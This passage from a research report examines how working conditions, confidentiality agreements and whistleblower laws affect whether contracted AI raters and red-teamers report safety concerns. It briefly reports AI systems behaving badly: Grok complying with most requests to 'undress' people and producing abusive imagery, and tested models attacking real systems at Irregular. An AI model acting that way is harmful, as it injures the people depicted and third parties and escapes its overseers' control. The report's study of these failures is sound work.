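Continuance commitment can look like loyalty from the outside. An annotator who has worked for one vendor for ten years may stay out of affection, or because her family depends on the wage. If she stays for the wage, she has a strong reason to keep quiet, whatever she thinks of either company. A survey that measured only affective commitment would record her as weakly attached and lead the researcher to expect her to leave. Some of Sama's workers feared for their livelihoods, so continuance commitment may explain more about the Nairobi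 case than the other two forms do.

### Duties to users, to a profession and to colleagues

Loyalty to a company may not be what motivates workers to raise concerns. The GlobalLogic rater who handled material on chemotherapy worried about a patient, not about the answer's effect on Google or GlobalLogic. Van Rossenberg and colleagues similarly treat the employer and the client as only two of the many things workers can be committed to.

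Contract workers may also be loyal to a profession. The doctors and lawyers whom vendors recruit were trained to put a patient or a court before an employer. If Ana were a pharmacist, she might object to the new instruction in all four rows of the table, because approving an answer without the warning would go against her idea of her job. Her team lead would also find it harder to dismiss her objection by saying that she had misunderstood warfarin.

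Despite these examples, reviews have found that personal moral values do not consistently predict whistleblowing across studies or settings. By one estimate, nearly half of whistleblowers may hope to gain something for themselves. Reporting also rises sharply when people receive a reward, but raters get no extra pay for questioning an instruction, and many platforms do not pay them for the time it takes.

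Contract workers may also feel attached to one another. *Work Motivation and Reactions to Injustice of Temporary Workers* examines how agency workers' identification with one another affects their reactions to unfair treatment. The union members at GlobalLogic seem to have had such ties, which could also help raters with a safety concern. But a group formed to improve pay and conditions may not want to use its influence on a disputed medical guideline.

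Loyalty seems more likely to affect whom a worker tells about a concern than whether they have one. Recognising that an answer could hurt someone takes knowledge and some sympathy for the user, neither of which depends on liking the vendor. Once Ana is worried, her loyalties affect whom she wants to protect, and so whether she first tells her team lead, the client or somebody outside. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and a strong effect of loyalty on the number of reports would count against it.

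### How a researcher could test the predictions

To compare fairly how readily raters report concerns, a researcher would have to give them all the same problem. Counting the flags in a vendor's system would not be enough, because a rater with no flags may have kept silent about ten dangerous instructions or never seen one.

A researcher could survey raters about their attachment to the vendor and the client, then some weeks later add an unsafe instruction to a batch of practice tasks. She would record who followed the instruction, who questioned it and whom they told. Because the survey came first, the reports could not have changed the loyalty scores. She should also ask whether each rater noticed the danger, to distinguish those who stayed silent about it from those who missed it. She would have to keep the batch out of the training data and tell everyone afterwards that the instruction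 was a test.

The study would need about 200 raters in each group to distinguish a reporting rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent by the usual statistical standards. That makes 800 for the four combinations, and more if one combination is rare. A vendor the size of GlobalLogic's rating operation in early 2025 could just about supply them, but it could not credibly run the survey itself, because a rater worried about her next contract is unlikely to tell her employer that she feels no loyalty to it.

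## How time limits, monitoring, flagging tools and turnover affect reporting

Ana's loyalties affect whom she would like to tell about a dangerous answer, but she also needs time to report it, a place to write it down and someone to read it, all of which the design of her job affects. Vendors and developers direct the work through management controls, which are rules, measures and tools such as task timers, quality scores and monitoring software. They use these controls mostly to make data cheap and consistent, and any effect on safety reports is a by-product.

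No published study appears to have measured how time limits, monitoring, flagging tools and turnover affect reporting. Researchers have measured some working conditions, such as how many raters find their time limits too short, and workers have described others. Any claim about how these conditions change the number of reports is therefore an inference, though sometimes a straightforward one.

### A survey of 160 American data workers

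The most useful figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them who had volunteered, for about an hour each on Zoom. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks.

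The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a fifth were self-employed.

People with a grievance were probably more likely to see the questionnaire and fill it in, and the union was campaigning for better conditions at the time. The percentages therefore describe these 160 people and may not hold for the whole workforce. The write-up is also careless in places, such as when it describes the 31 per cent of respondents who had experienced a suspension as "nearly a quarter".

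The published results cover workers' worries about AI in general. For example, 74 per cent were concerned about disinformation and 54 per cent about surveillance. The results do not include how many workers had seen a dangerous answer in their own tasks, told anyone about it or received a reply. One respondent in Arkansas, who worked for a GlobalLogic subcontractor, described a model that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, and called the advice completely false. This safety concern resembles Ana's, but the study does not mention whether the worker reported it.

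### Task timers

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

Workers can lose pay by working more slowly. A Telus worker said the company would pay for only five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. According to a former worker, tasks on some Outlier projects expire at the time limit and pay nothing.

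Suppose Ana has five minutes for the conversation about warfarin and ibuprofen, but needs three more to check the interaction and four to write a clear comment. If the vendor pays $15 an hour and only for the estimated time, she loses $1.75 for the seven extra minutes. She might accept that once, but not several times a day, and taking longer may also count against her.

Timers can distort red-teaming in a different way. The same former Outlier worker described a project that gave testers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. Testers were therefore unpaid for showing that a model could resist two hours of attack, which may be a good safety result. They also had a reason to submit the first small failure they found instead of pursuing a more serious one.

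Bonuses can add to time pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the Paris research collective DiPLab, told Reuters that the platform offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours (*Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*). Even a worker who didn't sleep would have only about seven minutes per task.

A time limit has a legitimate use because it stops people from padding their hours. The timing data could also help safety staff. If raters repeatedly run over on questions about medicines, the developer has a sign that these tasks are difficult before anyone writes a comment. If the timer paused while the comment box was open, Ana would lose much less by writing a comment.

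### Skipped tasks and automatic lockouts

More than 60 per cent of the survey's respondents escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because they had too little time, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. The published figures don't separate escalating from skipping. If a rater escalates an answer about warfarin, somebody with more authority should see it, but if she skips it, it may go to another rater who knows less about blood thinners.

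Skipping a task can still work as a weak form of reporting if the task goes to a specialist. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, until late 2024 Google encouraged raters who lacked the "critical expertise" for a specialised answer to pass it to someone who knew more, but then told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who had never heard of warfarin might have passed an answer about it to a pharmacist before the change, even without suspecting any danger, but might afterwards have given it a good rating for tone.

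The automatic lockouts that Stackhouse described in 2023 could affect Google's raters if they worked too slowly or released too many tasks that had too little time. A locked-out rater might wait days or weeks to get back to paid work. Careful raters therefore risked a lockout if they took the time to check answers, or if they repeatedly released tasks to avoid approving answers unchecked.

Stackhouse did not say how many tasks a rater can release before being penalized. A rater who does not know the limit will probably save her releases for tasks she cannot do. Without any limit, raters could take the easy tasks and leave the disturbing ones. The vendor could keep a limit without punishing caution by not counting releases that a rater marks as a safety concern, and checking a sample of them for abuse.

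Lockouts and suspensions are hard to challenge. In the survey, 88 per cent of the workers who had been suspended said they received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker emailed support and got what looked like a template reply, then regained access three months later because a manager intervened. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes another Outlier worker, in India, who lost his account and his earnings over an alleged policy breach that nobody properly explained. Neither worker said that a safety report had caused the suspension. But when a vendor gives no reason for a suspension, a worker who has recently complained and her colleagues may reasonably suspect a connection.

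### Quality scores and inadequate training

Only 14 per cent of respondents thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear and 36 per cent very unclear.

Quality scores often reward agreement with an answer key or another reviewer. If the guidelines tell raters to ignore missing drug warnings, and the key follows the guidelines, Ana loses points for marking down an answer that omits one. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of the worker's responses. Managers discouraged appeals and told workers to raise their average by earning more good scores.

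A good record can still help, since a manager with 50 urgent flags to read may sensibly start with the ones from raters who are usually right. But a rater who keeps objecting to a bad guideline may get a low score for those objections, so their flags would be read last.

The survey's main figure on training needs some care. The summary claims that 87 per cent of workers regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". The detailed answers are more informative:

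| How often workers got such tasks | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 20 per cent |
| Several times a week | 26 per cent |
| At least once a month | 37 per cent |
| Never | 13 per cent |

In the survey, 46 per cent of workers felt unprepared at least several times a week. A rater without training may miss a danger, or notice it but doubt herself and say nothing. The survey did not measure this effect on reporting, so it is an inference.

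### Monitoring on Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, alleging that it breaks European data protection law. The complaints concern Outlier, which more than 900,000 freelancers use. AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports that two went to Austria and one each to France, Italy and the Netherlands.

According to Reuters, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements, among other things, every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying an entire work session. Workers must also send identity documents and videos of their faces to a verification firm, Persona. Noyb wants regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how the platform assigns tasks.

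Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said that it discloses its practices to workers, that they consent, and that it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It said that some projects also use a separate tool to record time and screen activity, and that workers opt into this tool and switch it on themselves. There are no reports yet of a regulator ruling on the complaints.

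Outlier's own terms of August 2026 provide for a screenshot about once a minute on selected projects, and sometimes for video, according to Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026). The platform warns that the images may include open applications and private messages. It captures them only during active sessions on those projects, while the worker's screen sharing is on. This monitoring is separate from the trackers in noyb's complaints. Workers had already told Aisha Down, for the Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (2026), that a tool called Hubstaff could capture the websites they visited. A Scale AI source told her that the tool was used to pay workers accurately, not to actively monitor them.

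If Ana worked on such a project and spent five minutes telling a union organiser about the warfarin answer, about five screenshots might show the conversation. She could use her phone instead, but many people would take the monitoring as a warning not to talk. Meta's tracking of Sama's annotators could have had the same effect, if Grace described it correctly. A report from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung cites research that pervasive surveillance undermines trust and motivation at work. That research is about work in general, so applying it to safety reporting is again an inference.

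Monitoring could also protect a worker. A recording would show which answer Ana saw, when she flagged it and how long she spent checking. But she would need access to it, and Noyb says that four Outlier workers who asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 received no answer. As things stand, the vendor could use the recording against a worker more easily than she could use it to defend herself.

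A few workers have negotiated limits on monitoring. In 2024, contractors at Accenture who worked on Google Help won a union contract that bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements.

### Isolated workers and unnamed clients

Raters who cannot compare notes, as under GlobalLogic's chat rules, may each dismiss a strange answer as a one-off. Some separation is useful because independent scores give a developer more information than copied ones. The vendor can keep scores independent by hiding them until everyone has finished, and then let raters discuss what worried them.

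Hiding the client's name also makes a concern harder to judge and act on. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* describes a job code-named "Spoofy Doo" on Telus's platform that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. The article could not establish who ordered them. African workers on Appen's platform unknowingly contributed to a project for a secret American military unit. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about labelling satellite images and wondering what they were for.

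Developers have commercial reasons to keep their names secret, and raters who know whose model they are judging may favour or penalise it because of the brand. Ana could quote a project number in her report that the developer's safety staff would recognise, so the vendor would not have to tell her the client's name.

### Flag buttons and the power to stop work

Outlier's *Privacy Policy* lists the vendor's own mailboxes for support, legal, privacy and security matters, where workers can send complaints. It also states that the company may collect personal information from anyone who writes to report misuse or a breach of the law. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms*, Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, has claimed to offer a "24/7 anonymous hotline". The company mentioned the hotline in reply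 to a report on traumatic content, so its operators may be prepared to help distressed workers but not to handle reports of a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

A team lead can act on a report while the problem is still happening, whereas a report sent to a mailbox has no effect until somebody opens it. Reporting to a lead therefore helps most when the test itself is faulty. If a tester had noticed the open internet connection at Irregular, a lead with authority to stop the run could have prevented harm within minutes.

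Leads do not always have that authority. In the survey, a contractor on GlobalLogic's Google projects said that workers had to ask a lead before they could leave a task about subjects such as suicide or child abuse. The lead could move that worker to another task, but the same material would presumably go to the next worker. By contrast, a source told Down that Scale AI shuts down tasks when workers flag inappropriate content, and that nobody has to continue with them. Even if that is true, the client may not hear why a task was stopped.

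A lead who stops a queue over a doubtful answer may also cost dozens of colleagues an afternoon's wages, since only 30 per cent of the survey's respondents said they received pay when no tasks were available. This could make her reluctant to stop the queue and make Ana reluctant to ask. Paying people during a safety stop would cost little compared with an incident like Irregular's.

### Illegal material and the flagging system at xAI

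Many of the people who labelled data for xAI's chatbot Grok were xAI employees. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes the "human data team" as xAI staff and reports that it oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", but does not give details of the tutors' contracts. Outside workers probably contributed too, since Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* names xAI as a customer of Outlier. xAI is still a useful comparison because its own annotators worked for the developer without a vendor in between.

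Business Insider reported in September 2025 that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. At least 12 workers described seeing explicit or illegal content, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit*, and Grok had sometimes produced abusive material at a user's request. Workers said xAI had instructed them to flag illegal content in an internal system, which would quarantine it and keep it out of future training data, and had more recently required them to tell their managers as well.

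Quarantining an image protects the next version of the model, but does not by itself fix the version already in use, stop the user who requested the image or alert the authorities. An engineer, a moderator and whoever sends reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) are responsible for those tasks. US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the national clearing house for such reports. An annotator could therefore follow the original instruction fully without any of these people learning about the image. The later instruction to tell managers suggests that xAI saw this gap, although the workers' accounts do not include its reason for the change.

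The published figures do not show how often annotators' flags led to reports. NCMEC said xAI had filed no reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, according to *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material and AI-Generated CSAM*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. This would be more worrying if the workers had clearly seen such material that year, but the available accounts do not give dates for their flags.

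xAI later reported far larger numbers. Writing for the company to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April, Fernández (2026) put its reports to NCMEC at over 135,000 in 2025 and over 127,000 so far in 2026. That is about three times as many per day in 2026. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or both. Fernández did not separate AI-generated material from other material, so it would be wrong to compare these totals with the zero for 2024. Nor did he mention annotators.

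His letter also shows that a report can reach the right organisation and still be of limited use. In late 2025 NCMEC told xAI that its reports lacked details that would help the police. By 10 January 2026 xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information. An annotator who sees only an image and a prompt cannot supply the user's name or email address, so someone with access to account records has to add them.

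Whether the quarantine worked is in dispute. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI reused abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The claim is unproven, but if it is correct, the quarantine failed to keep abusive images out of training, which was its purpose.

### A problem xAI's staff saw months earlier

One person who worked with Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that users had often asked it to "undress" people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that it complied about 90 per cent of the time. The public scandal over such images began in late December, so at least one worker had a good idea of the problem about six months before it spread across X.

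xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025, according to two people, that rule no longer applied, and the worker on the image generator was told that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine. An image that would once have been an obvious fault could now be ordinary work. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, warned in Business Insider that a company without a hard line faces "more gray areas". Annotators have to decide whether to flag in each of them.

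Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images, but two people said these staff found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members.

Better flagging tools might not have changed much at xAI. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* (Gold, 2026) reports that a source told CNN that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok. If so, some warnings may have failed because managers disagreed with them, which better tools would not fix. xAI employed its annotators directly, so their warnings did not have to go through a vendor, but this gave them no power over the decision. xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

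### How long contracted workers stay

A concern can also be lost when a worker leaves. There seems to be no published turnover rate for annotators or red-teamers. The closest measure is from the American survey, where respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year and 21 per cent had stayed for more than three years.

Tenure is only a rough guide to turnover. If workers left at a constant rate and vendors replaced each of them, a median tenure of one year would mean that half leave within a year and that about 12 per cent of current workers have stayed longer than three years. The survey found a larger share of long-serving workers, so newer workers may leave faster than experienced ones. But a vendor that has just hired hundreds of people will also have a short median tenure, even if nobody leaves.

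OpenAI took about a year to block the phishing prompt that Labenz kept resubmitting. As a rough illustration, at the constant turnover rate, about half of the raters who reported such a fault would have left before it was fixed, and could no longer have asked their team leads what happened to their reports.

Job insecurity may affect reporting even before anyone leaves. A worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had to stay silent about the strain of distressing content because the company could end their job "at any moment". This is direct evidence that one worker feared speaking up, but about their own health rather than a model's safety. Insecurity could also make workers more willing to report if they expect to lose their jobs anyway. No study of annotators appears to have tested which effect is stronger.

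### Resignation, dismissal and the end of a contract

The three ways of leaving affect a safety concern differently. Most of the effects below are inferences from how the work is organised, supported by a few cases.

| How the worker leaves | How a concern gets lost | How it deters others | How it frees someone to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | She takes her knowledge with her, and a platform may not ask why she left | Weakly, although colleagues may conclude that complaining was pointless | She has no shifts left to lose, but may want a reference or more work from the vendor |
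| Dismissal | She can lose access to her messages and flagged tasks the same day | Strongly, especially if it follows a complaint | She has less to lose, unless she hopes for reinstatement or a settlement |
| End of a vendor's contract | The queue, the team leads and the people who knew the history may all go at once | Across the whole workforce, because one complaint seems to threaten everybody | Many former colleagues can confirm one another's accounts |

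Levario's dismissal shows why the second row is hard to measure. If it made his colleagues more willing to join the union but more cautious about writing in company channels, a count of safety flags would reflect only their caution.

The end of a contract may free the most workers to speak at once, but they can also lose touch with one another. Kamau talked to a newspaper after losing his job at Sama, while colleagues who hoped to work for another vendor had reason to stay quiet. An NDA can still bind workers after the job ends.

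A vendor can lose fewer concerns to turnover by asking departing workers about any that remain unresolved, and by assigning each open report to a role instead of a named manager. The Accenture contract for Google Help guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs, which leaves time for such a handover, but there is no time for one when a platform closes a project overnight.

The people who receive reports also leave. xAI's small safety team lost several members in the weeks before the scandal, according to Gold. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. xAI built its image-editing tools into X that month. The coverage does not give their reasons or establish that their leaving caused the failure. But an annotator who had warned one of them in the autumn would have needed a new contact just as the problem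 became urgent.

xAI has since advertised more safety jobs. Its new employees can use the earlier warnings only if someone kept the annotators' explanations along with the images. A system built to remove bad items from training data has little need to keep them.

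## Confidentiality agreements and the laws that protect contractors who report

An NDA may still bind an annotator after she leaves a vendor. She may also think it forbids more than it does, because few people consult a lawyer before starting a job at $15 an hour. Even a clear right to report is of little use if the vendor can dismiss her for using it. American laws written for AI mostly protect a developer's own employees, while the European Union's whistleblower rules explicitly cover the staff of suppliers.

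### What contracted workers sign

A vendor's employees typically sign an NDA with the vendor when they are hired. The vendor has promised its client secrecy and requires the same of everyone who handles the work. Clients sometimes check that these NDAs are in place. Amazon recommends labelling vendors to its cloud customers, and Silva found that it screens these vendors for cybersecurity and for whether their employees sign NDAs. She found no indication that it also screens them for working conditions.

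A sensitive project may require workers to sign a second agreement with the client, and either company could then bring a claim against them. Experts the developer recruits directly sign only with the developer.

Vendors rarely publish their NDAs, so it is hard to know what a typical rater's agreement says. OpenAI's terms for its bounty participants are among the few public descriptions of what an outside tester must keep secret.

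Platform workers also accept terms of use, usually by ticking a box. The terms often contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a waiver of the right to sue as a group. Silva cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation that found that one of the platforms Google used required workers to give up collective legal action. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court allowed employers to enforce such waivers against employees.

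An arbitration clause limits what a worker can do if a platform closes her account after she reports a danger. She has to pursue the claim alone, perhaps over a few hundred dollars, and few lawyers will take it. The hearing is usually private, so other workers may never find out if she wins. The clause doesn't stop anyone from reporting a danger or prevent a government agency from bringing its own case.

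Some contracts also forbid criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, describes how this became public in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left and risked losing shares worth almost $2 million. OpenAI then dropped the clause and said it would not cancel anyone's shares, but Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

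Raters have no shares to lose, so a vendor cannot put the same pressure on them. But OpenAI's agreements stayed secret for years even though hundreds of well-paid engineers may have signed them, so a similar clause in a vendor's contract could easily go unnoticed.

### What an NDA can forbid

Suppose Ana, the rater from the earlier examples, has signed a broad NDA in the United States. The NDA can lawfully stop her from posting the warfarin conversation online, showing the client's guidelines to a friend at another vendor, or describing an unreleased model at a party. It can probably also stop her from sending the conversation to a reporter, although a court might refuse to enforce it if the public interest in the story was strong enough.

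An NDA generally can't stop a contracted worker from reporting a suspected crime to the police or asking her own lawyer what the agreement means. If she is an employee, it can't stop her from discussing pay and hours with colleagues, because the law protects collective action. It also can't stop her from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that a developer has misled investors. The SEC's rule covers contractors because it protects any individual. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's NDAs broke such rules, but according to AIWI nobody has disclosed whether the agency acted.

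The law is least clear about reporting a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American courts usually let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. A judge might decide that a contract forbidding warnings about a dangerous chatbot does violate one, but Ana would find out only after she had given the warning and the vendor had sued her.

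Most people will not risk breaching an NDA, so it can keep workers from reporting concerns even where a court would not enforce it. The institute adds that a company may write a very broad NDA out of caution, without intending to silence anyone. There appears to be no published survey of what annotators think their agreements forbid. A vendor could remove much of the doubt with a paragraph listing the reports that the NDA does not restrict.

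### The immunity for trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret, such as the instructions Ana works from or the weaknesses of an unreleased model. Anyone who wrongly discloses one can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges, whether or not she signed an NDA.

Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to any individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers raters, freelancers and the staff of evaluation firms. The act also requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the act.

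Ana would still need to suspect that somebody had broken the law, and a bad answer about ibuprofen may not be illegal. The immunity also covers only trade-secret claims. Its wording does not prevent the vendor from dismissing her, and it does not clearly rule out a claim against her for breach of contract.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has additional rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. As of that January, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other developers have probably passed it since with newer models.

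In the text published by FindLaw, the act protects a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or a theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes harm. A covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

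Earlier drafts of the bill also protected contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the wording changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties in June. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved.

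A contracted worker could still try to claim protection in two ways, though neither is safe to rely on. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really its employee. A vendor's red-teamer could instead argue that the definition requires her to be an employee but does not specify whose. She is an employee of the vendor, and assessing the risk of such incidents may be her whole job. But the act prohibits retaliation only by the developer, so she would need evidence that the developer had, for example, asked the vendor to remove her. A court would also probably consider the decision to remove contractors from the bill.

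Even if Ana worked for OpenAI, the law would not cover her concern. A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Bad advice about blood thinners fits none of these, however many people it harms. A tester who had noticed the open internet connection at Irregular would have come closer to qualifying, because the models did attack real systems, but she would have needed to believe that the damage could exceed $1 billion.

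Under the act's protection clause, as published by FindLaw, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press seems to misread the act when it argues that the law protects people mostly after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but they determine whose job is covered rather than when an employee may report.

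The act gives the employees it covers some useful protections, but raters have no right to any of them. The developer can't use a contract to prevent a protected report. Once an employee has shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on each report, and inform directors every quarter.

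Critics disagree about the act's remedies. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, while the Institute for Law & AI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages under California's wider labour law. The institute is more concerned about the official penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

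### California's general whistleblower law

SB 53 leaves in place California's older whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which prohibits any employer from punishing an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law. It covers reports to the government, to someone with authority over her, or to another employee who can investigate. According to Borkenheim's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, the California Supreme Court has confirmed that the law protects only employees.

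That ruling excludes self-employed workers on platforms such as Outlier, but not a vendor's employees in California. If such an employee tells the Attorney General that a developer has violated SB 53 by publishing false statements about its safety testing, section 1102.5 should protect her against her vendor. Her position is weaker if she instead tells engineers at the developer, which could fix the problem, because she would have to show that they had authority over her.

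### New York's two laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the lack of whistleblower protection as a difference from SB 53. The act requires the state to let the public report critical safety incidents, so a rater could file a report, but the act would not protect her job.

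New York workers can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is better for contractors than SB 53. Its text, reproduced in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, defines an employee to include independent contractors who work personally for a business and don't employ anyone themselves. These contractors can report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The danger doesn't have to violate a law or threaten a minimum number of deaths.

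A worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before reporting to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. The law does not protect reports to journalists. If her employer retaliates, she has two years to sue, and a court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and, in the worst cases, punitive damages.

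A freelance red-teamer whom a developer hires directly in New York therefore has fairly strong protection. A rater employed by a vendor is in a weaker position because the law covers an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". Her employer is the vendor, but the developer decides whether to release the model. She could argue that the vendor itself engages in a dangerous practice when it tells raters to approve dangerous answers. That argument might work for an unsafe instruction, but it is harder to apply to a fault in a model that the vendor only scored.

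### The proposed federal act

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to AIWI, it would protect good-faith reports about AI dangers, make restrictive NDAs unenforceable against such reports, and let whistleblowers go to court despite an arbitration clause. Whistleblowers who lost their jobs could claim double back pay.

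The bill as introduced appears to cover independent contractors as well as employees. It is less clear how it would treat a vendor's employee who reports a danger in the client's model and then loses her job at the vendor. In 2026, AIWI described the bill as still moving through Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

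### The European Union's directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. Article 4 covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, former workers, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A rater at an outsourcing firm, a freelancer on a platform and an evaluator at a specialist company can therefore all qualify.

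The directive applies only to certain fields of EU law. It has covered data protection and product safety from the start, and the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An annotator could now report, for example, that a developer had hidden a serious incident that the AI Act required it to disclose. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The European AI Office has run an anonymous online channel for such reports since November 2025.

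Going to the press is riskier. The directive protects a public disclosure if the whistleblower first reported to an authority and received no adequate response within the time limit, usually three months. It also protects her if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that an authority would probably not deal with the problem.

An employer can't use an NDA to remove these rights. If a worker suffers after making a report, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also counts cancelling a contract for services early as retaliation, and it protects a whistleblower's colleagues and the company she works for. On paper, this addresses what Sama's staff feared. A developer that cancelled a European vendor's contract because one annotator had reported a breach could be liable to both the vendor and the annotator.

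However, the directive protects reports of dangerous behaviour only if they concern a breach of the relevant EU law or an act that defeats that law's purpose. It also requires developers with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel for their own workers, but lets them choose whether to open it to others, including their suppliers' staff.

### Contractors at nuclear plants

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act has long protected employees of a nuclear plant's contractors and subcontractors as well as the operator's own staff. A subcontractor's welder who is dismissed for reporting a safety violation to her boss or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can seek reinstatement, back pay and damages through the Department of Labor.

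The NRC also prohibits agreements that discourage workers from raising safety concerns with it. Because it can penalise a plant's operator, the operator has a reason to prevent its contractors from retaliating. No AI developer in the United States has a comparable incentive. If Google had been operating a nuclear plant with Appen as its contractor, it might have had to answer to a regulator for the dismissals of Appen's six raters.

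Nuclear operators need a licence and must follow detailed safety rules, so a worker can report a specific violation. AI developers have few such rules, so copying section 211 would not help Ana much unless the law also protected reports of dangers that are legal. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways also protect contractors, and cover reports of safety hazards as well as violations.

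The following table compares the laws for contracted workers.

| Law | Does it cover contracted workers? | For what concern? | Reported to whom? | With what remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
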